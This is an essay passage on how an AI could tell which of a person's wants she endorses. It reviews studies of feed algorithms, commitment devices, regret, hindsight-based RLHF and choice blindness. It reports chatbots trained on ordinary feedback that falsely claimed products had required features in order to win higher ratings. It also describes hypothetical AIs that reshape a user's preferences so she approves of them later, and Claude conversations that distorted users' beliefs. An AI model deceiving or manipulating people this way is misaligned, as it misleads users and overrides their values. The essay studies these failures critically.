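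People rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's feed. The algorithm also picked angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Milli and colleagues conclude that it served people's revealed preferences better than their stated ones, especially in politics. The two differed little on other topics, so an AI that inferred Ana's taste in cooking videos from what she watches might be roughly right.

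They also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a real feed of this kind might look different. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with stated wants. The survey asked people what they wanted to see, not whether they were glad to want it. Someone could truthfully say she wants to see less from her opponents and still wish she were more open to them.

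In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that some kinds of choice match people's stated values much better than others. They recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. A language model labeled the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and the researchers compared these with the values each participant said they held.

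Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with people's own (−0.150). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts to argue with. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people.

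Following an account is plausibly better evidence than replying to a post, because people usually follow someone after a moment's thought and can stop at any time, while they may reply in anger. But an AI that gave more weight to calm choices would again be making a normative assumption, and it could be wrong about particular people, such as someone who is proud of answering every false claim she sees.

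A person's choices may also partly reflect how the feed has changed her. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a recommender can predict people better if it makes them more predictable. Ana may have had no particular taste for silly clips until her feed had shown them to her for a year. Ashton and Franklin don't think such a change is always bad, since some people welcome it. They argue that only the person's attitude toward her own preferences can show whether a change is welcome, and that a recommender would need information about that attitude before it could use her choices as a guide.

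### When behavior changes

In his 1984 paper "Against Parsimony", the economist Albert Hirschman considered how anyone could observe such attitudes, which he called metapreferences. He argued that they would add nothing to our account of a person if they always agreed with her choices, and that we would begin to doubt she had them if they always disagreed. We can be sure she has them only when her behavior changes.

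Hirschman's test is useful but strict. The unwilling addict who never manages to quit would fail it, though he clearly disowns his craving. Some attitudes also give people no reason to change. Ashton and Franklin describe a guilty pleasure as something a person likes while disliking that she likes it, and they note that she may not want to lose it. If Ana regards her videos that way, she may keep watching them for years without trying to stop. Behavior also often changes for unrelated reasons. If Ana takes a job that starts at six, she will probably scroll less, whatever she thinks of scrolling.

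A deliberate attempt to change is more informative, particularly if the person pays for it. Economists have studied such attempts using commitment devices, arrangements by which people restrict or penalize their own later choices. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested one with smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group of them a special savings account. Those who accepted had to deposit at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and could add more but withdraw nothing for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back without interest. If they failed or didn't show up, the bank gave it all to charity.

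Eleven percent of the smokers offered the account signed up, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. The researchers gave surprise tests six months after the contracts ended, when no money was at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, including the large majority who turned it down, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9 to 15 percent passed.

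A smoker who was content to smoke had nothing to gain from this account, so signing up is good evidence of wanting to quit. Yet 66% of those who signed up failed to quit, even though they had bet their own money on it. An observer who inferred what they wanted from their smoking alone would have been wrong. Refusing is much harder to interpret, because some of the 89% who refused may have been happy to smoke, but others may have had no money to spare or expected to fail. Signing up also does not show that a smoker disowned the craving, since worry about their lungs would have been reason enough to sign.

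Commitments that cost nothing are much weaker evidence. In the same experiment, the bank offered another group of smokers wallet-sized cards with unpleasant pictures of smoking's effects. Over 99% accepted them, according to *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary from J-PAL, a research center that studies anti-poverty programs. A year later, fewer than half remembered the cards and knew where they were, and the cards had no effect on quitting. J-PAL adds that nobody knows how much of the savings account's effect came from the money at stake rather than from the staff who visited some clients to collect deposits. A smoker who signed up partly for the visits would still have wanted to quit, but other commitment devices attract people for reasons unrelated to self-control. Giné and colleagues mention an earlier account that locked up customers' savings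 until they reached a goal. Some customers may have wanted it to keep the money from their spouses.

People also sign up for commitments by mistake. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited at least 8 times in the next four weeks. They made the same offer for 12 and 16 visits. Anyone who didn't want to put pressure on herself should have taken the unconditional money, but 64% chose the 8-visit condition, 49% chose 12 and 32% chose 16. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that people wanted help getting themselves to exercise.

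The researchers also offered $80 on condition that people visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these contracts. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, though no one can need help with both. Carrera and colleagues ruled out the possibility that people had confused the two offers or weren't taking them seriously. They think many people misjudged an unfamiliar offer and some may simply like to say yes.

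Even a modest error rate can mislead an observer when few people want an option. In an example from Carrera and colleagues, 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong option. As a result, 14% choose the contract, and fewer than a third of them want it.

Carrera and colleagues also told some members how often they had visited in the past, and that members tended to overestimate how often they would come. These people became more aware of their weakness and less willing to commit to more visits. That makes sense, because someone who knows she often skips the gym also knows she may lose the $80. So refusing a commitment device is poor evidence that a person is satisfied with how she behaves.

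A subtler measure worked better. Someone who expects to visit eight times should value a bonus of a dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, she must also value the bonus's effect on her behavior. On average, members did pay more, and the researchers estimate that they valued getting themselves to the gym at $1.78 per visit. Random mistakes largely cancel out, because people can value the bonus too little as well as too much, but only across a large group. The result therefore shows that gym members on average wanted to go more often than they expected to, but it doesn't show whether any particular member did.

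### Ana installs a time limit

Suppose Ana sets her phone to lock the video app at half past eleven. An AI that wanted to learn from this could use Bayes' rule, which says how far to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. All the numbers that follow are invented. Say the AI begins with even odds that she disowns her want to scroll or endorses it. It also assumes that someone who disowned the want would install a limit with probability 0.30, and someone who endorsed it with probability 0.06. The probability that she disowns it is then

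(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.06) = 0.83

Now suppose the AI thinks that people who endorse their scrolling install limits fairly often, with probability 0.20. They might have an early meeting that week, or a partner who complains about the light, or they might have tapped "yes" when the phone suggested it, like the gym members who accepted whatever contract was on offer. The calculation becomes

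(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.60

Ana did the same thing in both cases. At 0.83 an AI might reasonably help her keep to the limit, while at 0.60 it should probably do no more than ask. The difference comes entirely from the AI's view of what a contented person would do, which depends on a normative assumption. Data from other users could make the likelihoods more accurate, but the AI would first have to know which of those users disowned their wants. To find out, it could ask them and assume they answered correctly, or look for regret and assume that regret is a reliable sign.

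Even odds also leave out the possibility that Ana has no attitude toward the want, which may be the most likely one. Suppose the AI gives that possibility a prior probability of 0.6, and gives 0.2 each to her disowning and endorsing the want. Suppose also that the probability of installing a limit is 0.30 for someone who disowns the want, 0.06 for someone who endorses it, and 0.10 for someone with no attitude. Ana's installing a limit then raises the probability that she disowns the want from 0.2 to 0.45, and lowers the probability that she has no attitude from 0.6 to 0.45.

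Whether Ana keeps to the limit afterward is further evidence, and how much it should count again depends on assumptions. If she overrides the limit on most nights, that fits with her endorsing the scrolling, but two thirds of the smokers who signed a contract also went on smoking. If the AI puts the probability of frequent overrides at 0.9 for someone who endorses the want and 0.7 for someone who disowns it, its estimate from the first calculation that she disowns it falls only from 0.83 to 0.80.

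If she instead deletes the limit on a Sunday afternoon, when she is rested and has no wish to scroll, the AI might put the probabilities at 0.50 and 0.05, and its estimate would fall to 0.33. But the AI gives the deletion so much weight because it assumes that Ana knows her own mind better on Sunday afternoon than at half past midnight.

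## Regret and later approval as evidence

An AI that trusts Ana's judgment on a Sunday afternoon over her judgment at half past midnight could also consider what she thinks of an evening once it is over. Armstrong counted regret among the signs an AI could use to learn what people consider their own mistakes. If Ana wakes at seven and wishes she had put the phone down at eleven, she seems to reject the desire that kept her up.

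Regret doesn't always show that a person disowns the want she acted on. Regret is usually about an action, while disowning is an attitude toward a want. People also use "regret" in more than one sense, as Elizabeth Harman (2009) notes in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. In the strict sense, someone regrets what she did if, all things considered, she would prefer not to have done it. But people also say they regret something when they see a drawback in it but would do it again. Ana may be sorry about the lost sleep and still think the evening was worth it.

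Even strict regret can have causes unrelated to what Ana endorsed. Suppose she stayed up late and her boss phones at six with an emergency. She wishes she had slept, but on any other morning she would have been content, so she regrets her bad luck. Or suppose she stayed up for a series and then learned that its makers had canceled it before the ending. She wouldn't have started it if she had known, but she has no objection to wanting to watch a good series.

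A person may also regret an act because her values have changed since. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would dislike the life if he took it up. If he became a poet and regretted it, his regret would be sincere, but it wouldn't show that he had disowned the ambition when he acted on it.

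Repetition makes some of these explanations unlikely. By her fortieth late night, Ana knows how the morning will feel, so bad luck or new information probably doesn't explain why she regrets it again. If she also predicts at midnight that she will be sorry, and stays up anyway, she sounds much more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But repetition doesn't help if her preferences change every night and change back every morning. At midnight she wants to be amused, at seven she is tired and has a meeting, and each time she may sincerely reject what she wanted before. Treating her morning judgment as authoritative is another normative assumption, though probably one many people would accept for themselves. She may also regret only that she chose videos over sleep. If she wished she didn't feel drawn to her phone at all, that would be better evidence that she disowns the desire.

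### What Claude users regretted

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has looked for regret in its own records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They were studying what they call situational disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or leads them to make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs or to act against their values.

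A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about her illness. The doctor could override what the patient wants, even if that never happens. Similarly, a user who lets Claude make many of her decisions gives it the potential to distort her actions, even if every decision happens to suit her.

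Claude models rated the conversations. A small model screened out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of those given by human graders. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

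Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs that it had happened. For actions and value judgments, the signs included regret and resentment, such as a user telling Claude she couldn't believe she had listened to it. This gets around the problem of unobserved values, because a user who says this reveals a mismatch with her values without stating them. For beliefs, the signs included acting on something false.

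The researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 270) and signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% (about 720). They detected no distorted value judgments.

The regretted actions included many messages drafted or coached by Claude that users had sent to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Some users said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. This resembles the unwilling addict's complaint that the force moving him is not his own. But many of these messages had also gone badly, with recipients blocking the sender or turning them down, so we can't tell how many users would have disowned a message that won their partner back. Disowning a message also doesn't imply disowning the desire behind it, since someone who cringes at the words Claude wrote to her former partner may be entirely at ease with wanting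 him back.

Most users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them said they still believed. An AI that treated the absence of regret as approval would count these conversations as successes.

Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound. They could see only single conversations, so they would miss a user who sent a message, regretted it days later and never told Claude. Other people may not notice for years that they have been acting against their values. For the same reasons, the failure to detect any distorted value judgments is weak evidence that there were none. The rates could also be too high, since the researchers warn that their classifiers sometimes misjudge conversations. Wrongly flagging just one conversation in 10,000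 would account for more than half of the 0.018%.

Users' approval at the time was an even worse guide. The researchers also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs up more often than average, and so did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments got a thumbs up much less often than average, but that result is partly circular because regret was one of the signs.

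Each of these ratings applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may have a robust desire to defer. If so, a thumbs up from someone who had let Claude make a decision for them could reflect real endorsement.

### Seeing the outcome before judging

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. A customer who has just taken a chatbot's advice on which television to buy doesn't yet know whether it will suit her, so her rating depends on what she expects. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising her expectations. The researchers propose simulating what happens next and showing the rater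 the outcome before asking for a rating.

In simplified form, the two kinds of rating track these quantities:

Foresight value = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from what the customer believes

Hindsight value = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from a model of the world

Here s is the state of the world after the conversation, such as which features the television really has. The customer's preferences are θ, and U measures how well things go for her according to those preferences. Making her too optimistic can raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her. The simulation can therefore remove the incentive to mislead her even if it is inaccurate.

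Liang and colleagues tested this by training small language models to advise shoppers. Each shopper chose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see, and a larger language model simulated both the shoppers and the outcomes. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked what the shopper needed scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. Under ordinary feedback, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. In one case the chatbot said two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did. Under simulated hindsight, satisfaction and the score rose together.

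The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the chatbots. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

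| | Chatbot trained on ordinary feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they saw the results. Regret was a good guide in this experiment because what participants knew was the main thing that changed between the two ratings. The researchers gave them their requirement, and it never changed. The formulas also contain the same θ, and no participant had any occasion to disown a want.

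A simulated morning would be useful to Ana if she underestimates how tired she will be. If she already knows, the simulation adds nothing, and her verdict will depend on her preferences at the time. An AI that could change those preferences would have another way to earn a good rating.

### Judging a year from its last day

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, allow for this possibility. They assume that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and propose conditions that the changes should meet. One is that the person should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it:

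D(τ; θ_T) < ε

The trajectory, τ, is the full history of the world, the person's beliefs and preferences, and the AI's actions, up to a final time T. Her preferences at that time are θ_T. D measures how dissatisfied she is with the trajectory, judged by those preferences, and it is high if she thinks some readily available change would have made things better. The limit ε is the most dissatisfaction we will tolerate.

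Judging an AI by a person's later regret or approval catches problems that a thumbs up at the time would miss. If Ana enjoys scrolling through videos every night but regrets in December that she spent the year that way, the AI that supplied the videos fails this test. It passes if it nagged her to go to bed and she is grateful at the end of the year.

But an AI can also pass by changing Ana. Suppose that in January she disowns her scrolling and wishes she wanted to read novels instead. The AI could help her stop, which is difficult, but it helps her stop minding instead. It tells her, truthfully, that many people unwind this way and that one late night does little harm. It moves her meetings to later in the morning, finds her better videos and no longer mentions the novels. By December she has lost interest in reading and feels fine about her evenings. When the AI asks about her year, she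 says she is glad to be rid of the guilt and would change nothing. D is close to zero, although the Ana of January would have been dismayed.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her. She ends up truly satisfied, but she is eating the food she had asked it not to give her.

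Judging the AI by the preferences people start with instead can trap them. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a believer he would want to see them all the time. An AI that followed his initial preferences would protect him from becoming a believer, but if he already was one when he started using it, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the AI would have to do nothing.

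They also point out that the same mathematics, interpreted differently, can describe influence we would welcome. Some people pay a therapist to help them feel less guilty about harmless habits, and Ana's year with the AI might have much the same mathematical description.

### When gladness is poor evidence

Harman explains how later approval can be entirely reasonable and still be a bad reason for the choice that led to it. A fourteen-year-old considering having a child can predict that she will love him and be glad she had him. She won't be deluded, and she may recognize that her life would have gone better if she had waited. But predicting that she will be glad gives her no reason to conceive now.

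The mistake rests on the principle that you should prefer something now if you can expect to reasonably prefer it in the future, when you will be no worse informed and no worse a judge of value. Harman calls this Reflection for Desires. It fails for preferences because what it is reasonable to prefer changes as our attachments and characters change. The young mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her son, and before she conceives she has no son to love. A similar principle may be true of beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same.

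Harman's closest case to Ana's involves someone considering joining the army reserves. She likes her tendency to challenge authority, but knows that the army would make her more respectful of it and pleased with the change. Her later approval would reflect the character the army gave her. Harman is asking what this person should do, while the endorsed-desire standard concerns which wants she approves of. The objection to relying on later approval seems at least as strong under that standard, because a preference that Ana acquires by December is poor evidence of what she endorsed in January.

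Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually good evidence. She expects to be glad tomorrow that she worked on a paper instead of going to a movie because working is the better choice. Later gladness is not good evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, come from love for someone, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Ana in December may well have trouble identifying with a version of herself who reads novels.

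People can also come to approve of something because they have no alternative. The philosopher Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences, which adjust to a reduced set of options without the person noticing. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) discusses an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The son's gladness may be sincere, but the father can't justify the injury by predicting it. The injury removes most of the other lives his son could have led, so the father can't tell real approval from making the best of it.

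Ana's approval could be adaptive even without any AI involved. If she works two jobs and midnight is her only free hour, she may come to love scrolling because little else fits into it. That doesn't mean she wouldn't want a free evening. But it is easy to dismiss people's satisfaction too quickly on these grounds. Howard argues that a deaf person's gladness about being deaf needn't be adaptive, because facing hardships is different from having fewer worthwhile lives to choose from, and many of the hardships come from how other people treat deafness.

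In other cases the intervention directly produces the approval. Howard discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs, after which the patient approves of both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can explain why the patient will be glad only by saying that the treatment will make him glad. Rawls thought this approval was irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. The same question arises when patients later approve of involuntary treatment.

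Howard thinks Rawls goes too far, since all our values have causes. A child whose parents force her to take piano lessons may grow up to value music for reasons she can explain and defend, and then her approval does count as some evidence. This seems right about piano lessons, but it helps less with Ana. She can defend her evenings in December because the AI has spent a year giving her the reasons.

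### Repairs

Howard's solution is to look at the person's likely attitudes under every option. Approval supports a choice if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. It can also support a choice if the person's approval of the alternative would be suspect. The clown's father can predict that his son will be glad if he leaves his son's legs alone. Nothing about that gladness is suspect, so he should leave them alone.

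This comparison often favors neither option. A deaf child may grow up glad that his parents chose a cochlear implant, or equally glad that they didn't. Howard concludes that such parents have to decide on other grounds. Ana, too, would probably be glad in December whether the AI had soothed her or helped her read and sleep, so the AI can't cite her approval in favor of either course.

Choosing the option a person would later be gladder about doesn't work either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping. She shouldn't have a fifth child, even though she would love the child intensely and be much gladder about having it than about having stopped at four.

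Kanwal and Tran combine their condition with others. One is that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not grow. Ana's AI would meet it, because it told her the truth. Another limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. The AI would do very well on that, because it ended the conflict by wearing down the commitment. They also want an AI that is unsure of someone's preferences to keep her options open, which would count against letting her forget the novels.

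Their limit on influence is more promising. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under the AI's policy, π, with those she would have under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀])

Here d is the distance between the two sets of preferences at time t. The AI must keep d small at every moment and keep its total over time within a limit. If the baseline is Ana without the AI, still wishing she read novels, d grows all year and the AI eventually fails. But if the baseline is Ana with her ordinary video feed, which might have weakened the same wish, d could be small enough for the AI to pass. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, but suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an AI used in education.

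Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This would rule out the soothing, since Ana objects to it in January. It might also rule out helping her read, if she would object to that after coming to love her late nights. Kanwal and Tran complain that inaction always passes this test, so an AI that followed it would often do nothing.

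Their own limit has a related weakness. They concede that comparing the AI with no intervention is a reasonable way to prevent manipulation but inadequate for problems like addiction, where leaving people alone leaves the harm in place. An AI that helped Frankfurt's unwilling addict lose his craving would change his preferences a great deal, and under the limit this would count against the AI, just as the change in Ana does. The difference is that the addict wants to change, and to know this the AI would have to learn his attitude before it began to influence him.

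## Asking the person directly

An AI could skip much of this guesswork by asking Ana whether she is glad to want her nightly videos. If she says yes, she may be reporting an endorsement she already had, or the question may have led her to form one. Psychologists have studied how closely people's answers reflect attitudes they already hold, in some cases by secretly changing the answers.

### Defending a choice one never made

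In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

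Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including the times they said later that something had seemed wrong. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

Most people then explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters judged these explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as a smile, when the woman in the photograph they were shown looked solemn. Some trace of the real choice may therefore have survived.

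In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people notice when their recorded moral opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, including one on whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to combat terrorism. A strip of paper then came off the questionnaire and exposed reversed versions of two statements, so that each person's ratings of those two now expressed the opposite opinion. When participants read these answers aloud and discussed them, they corrected just under half, and 53% of participants argued unequivocally against at least one of their original opinions. People were more likely to correct a reversal when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals at the very ends of the scale.

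Perhaps some participants noticed and were too polite to object. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy, since anyone can misread a form, and Vogel's thesis at Lund University found that people miss false feedback even when told to look for it. But reluctance probably explains why some people didn't object. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers, as the raters in RLHF do, then swapped some of their choices and asked them to justify the answer they had rejected. They failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps. Yet 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine described it afterward without having objected once. An AI company collecting their ratings could not have told which of them had noticed.

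These experiments don't show that people generally invent their reasons. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared how people made choices with how they said they had made them, across five studies. The accuracy of their accounts varied widely but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. So Ana may know quite well why she picks one video over another. Whether she approves of wanting to watch videos at all is a different question, and none of these experiments measured people's attitudes toward their own wants.

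### When the altered answer lasts

A false answer can also change what people prefer later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and then asked them to choose from the same pairs again. People picked the face they had originally chosen 93% of the time when there had been no swap, 57% of the time after a swap, and 44% of the time after a swap they hadn't noticed. So after an unnoticed swap, they more often picked the face they had first rejected. A second experiment ruled out the explanation that they had looked at that face for longer. The researchers suggest that people partly infer what they like from what they believe they chose.

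In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that altering people's survey answers could still affect their political attitudes a week later. In two experiments with 372 people in total, a tablet moved two of each person's answers about Swedish policy to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of these changes. A week later, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the new side. Among the answers the tablet had left alone, 12% and 17% had switched sides.

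That comparison probably overstates the effect, because people mostly accepted changes to opinions they were less sure of, which might have drifted anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the untouched ones is fairer, since the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. By this measure, the alteration moved opinions by 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and by roughly 5 to 7 points after a week.

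Any AI that remembers conversations could attribute a view to someone who never expressed it and lead them to adopt it. Suppose Ana's assistant confuses her with her sister and says, "You told me you wished you didn't want these videos so much." If Ana has never thought about it, she has no firm opinion that would help her correct the mistake. She may agree, offer a reason, and begin to feel that way. She would then sincerely say that she disowns the want, but the assistant's mistake would have caused her to.

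### Asking the same question again

People also change their answers when nobody deceives them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were the same across sessions and appeared twice in each, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them.

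On average, people gave their less common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so a little over a third of the time, so the 20% rate is more than half of what guessing would produce. Answers were least stable when people found a comparison difficult, and people who weighed more factors changed their answers more. People who took longer to answer were also slightly less consistent, which suggests that haste wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency.

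Some participants relied more and more on the factor they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should trust their earlier answers. But they may instead have been working out what they thought, in which case it should trust the later ones. The AI can't tell from the choices alone which of these happened.

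Ana knows her own evenings far better than these participants knew the patients, so her answers might be more consistent. But whether she is glad to want the videos also depends on conflicting considerations, such as sleep, pleasure and the jokes she shares with her sister. An AI shouldn't be surprised if her answer changes from one week to the next.

### Questions that change behavior

Asking people about a behavior can change how often they do it, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. In one example from *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, students who answered questions about their intentions to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later.

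Asking people whether they will do something has a small average effect on whether they do it. Wood and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and estimated the effect at 0.24 standard deviations. If 50% of people who weren't asked did something, about 60% of those who were asked would do it. *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?* cites another meta-analysis with an estimate of only 0.09, or about 54% in the same example, and warns that even this may be too high because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title as Wood and colleagues' review, conclude that the case for using the effect in public health is limited. The cause of the effect is also unclear, because Wood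 and colleagues found little support for the explanations they examined.

One question about bedtime is therefore unlikely to affect Ana much. But the effect of asking is larger for behavior that people consider desirable. If an AI asks whether she intends to be asleep by eleven, she may go to bed earlier because it asked. If it then treated her earlier bedtimes as independent evidence that she disowned the scrolling, it would be mistaking its own influence for her opinion.

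### Report, decision or polite guess

Suppose the AI asks Ana whether she is glad to want the videos, and she says, "Yes, I suppose I am." She may be reporting an approval she formed some time ago, she may have just made up her mind, or she may have no opinion and be giving the answer that seems most agreeable. The AI could make the last of these less likely by telling her that "I've never thought about it" is a good answer. The table lists possible follow-ups and what we might expect in each case, though nobody seems to have tested them on endorsements.

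| Follow-up | If she was reporting | If she decided on the spot | If she was guessing politely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether she had thought about it before | She remembers a particular occasion | She says the question is new to her | She is vague |
| Ask again in two weeks, with the wording reversed | She gives the same opinion | She usually gives the same opinion and may remember deciding | She tends to agree with the new wording |
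| Offer to act on her answer, for example by turning off her bedtime reminder | She accepts, or has already turned it off | She accepts and starts to plan around her evenings | She hesitates or changes the subject |

None of these signs is conclusive. A person can forget when she formed an opinion, and someone who has just decided may change her mind for good reasons. Asking the question again works only if the AI doesn't remind her of her first answer, since she might repeat it to be consistent.

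What the AI asks about also matters. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with the faces but added an interview after some of the choices. The interviewer kept the photograph face down and helped the participant recall the moment of choosing, asking what she had seen and felt and steering her away from justifications. Participants who had this help detected 80% of the swaps. Recalling a face in detail makes it easier to spot the wrong photograph, so the result is better evidence that people could remember their choice than that they knew the reasons for it. Still, it suggests that an AI should ask Ana what went through her mind last night before it asks why she likes the videos.

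Asking for reasons may even strengthen an opinion she didn't have. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people who accepted an altered answer and then explained it moved about 10 points further toward it than people who only confirmed it. But those asked to explain also corrected more of the alterations, which weakens this evidence because the alterations they accepted may have concerned opinions they held less firmly.

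### Why a new answer may be enough

If Ana makes up her mind only when the AI asks, her endorsement is still hers. The endorsed-desire standard doesn't require her to have approved of a want for any set length of time. If her sister asks whether she minds having become so fond of crosswords, Ana might think for a moment and say she is delighted. Nobody would dismiss her answer because she hadn't considered the question before.

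Counting only attitudes that no experimenter could reverse would also exclude too much. Hall and colleagues note that this standard would imply that half the Swedish population had no real opinions on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that some of the flexibility they found may be reasonable openness on difficult questions.

This defense works only if the question didn't steer her. "Don't you wish you could put that phone down?" and "Isn't it nice to have something to look forward to?" invite opposite answers. A practical test is to tell Ana how and why the AI asked, and see whether she stands by her answer. If she formed an opinion because of a false record of her own words, and dropped it on learning of the mistake, that opinion would fail the test. Even a carefully worded question will have some influence, because it implies that there is something to consider, and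 Ana may have been content before anyone brought it up.

A new endorsement also counts only from the time she forms it. It can justify finding her a good video tonight, but it doesn't show that she endorsed last year's scrolling. A new endorsement is often enough for an AI deciding what to do next.

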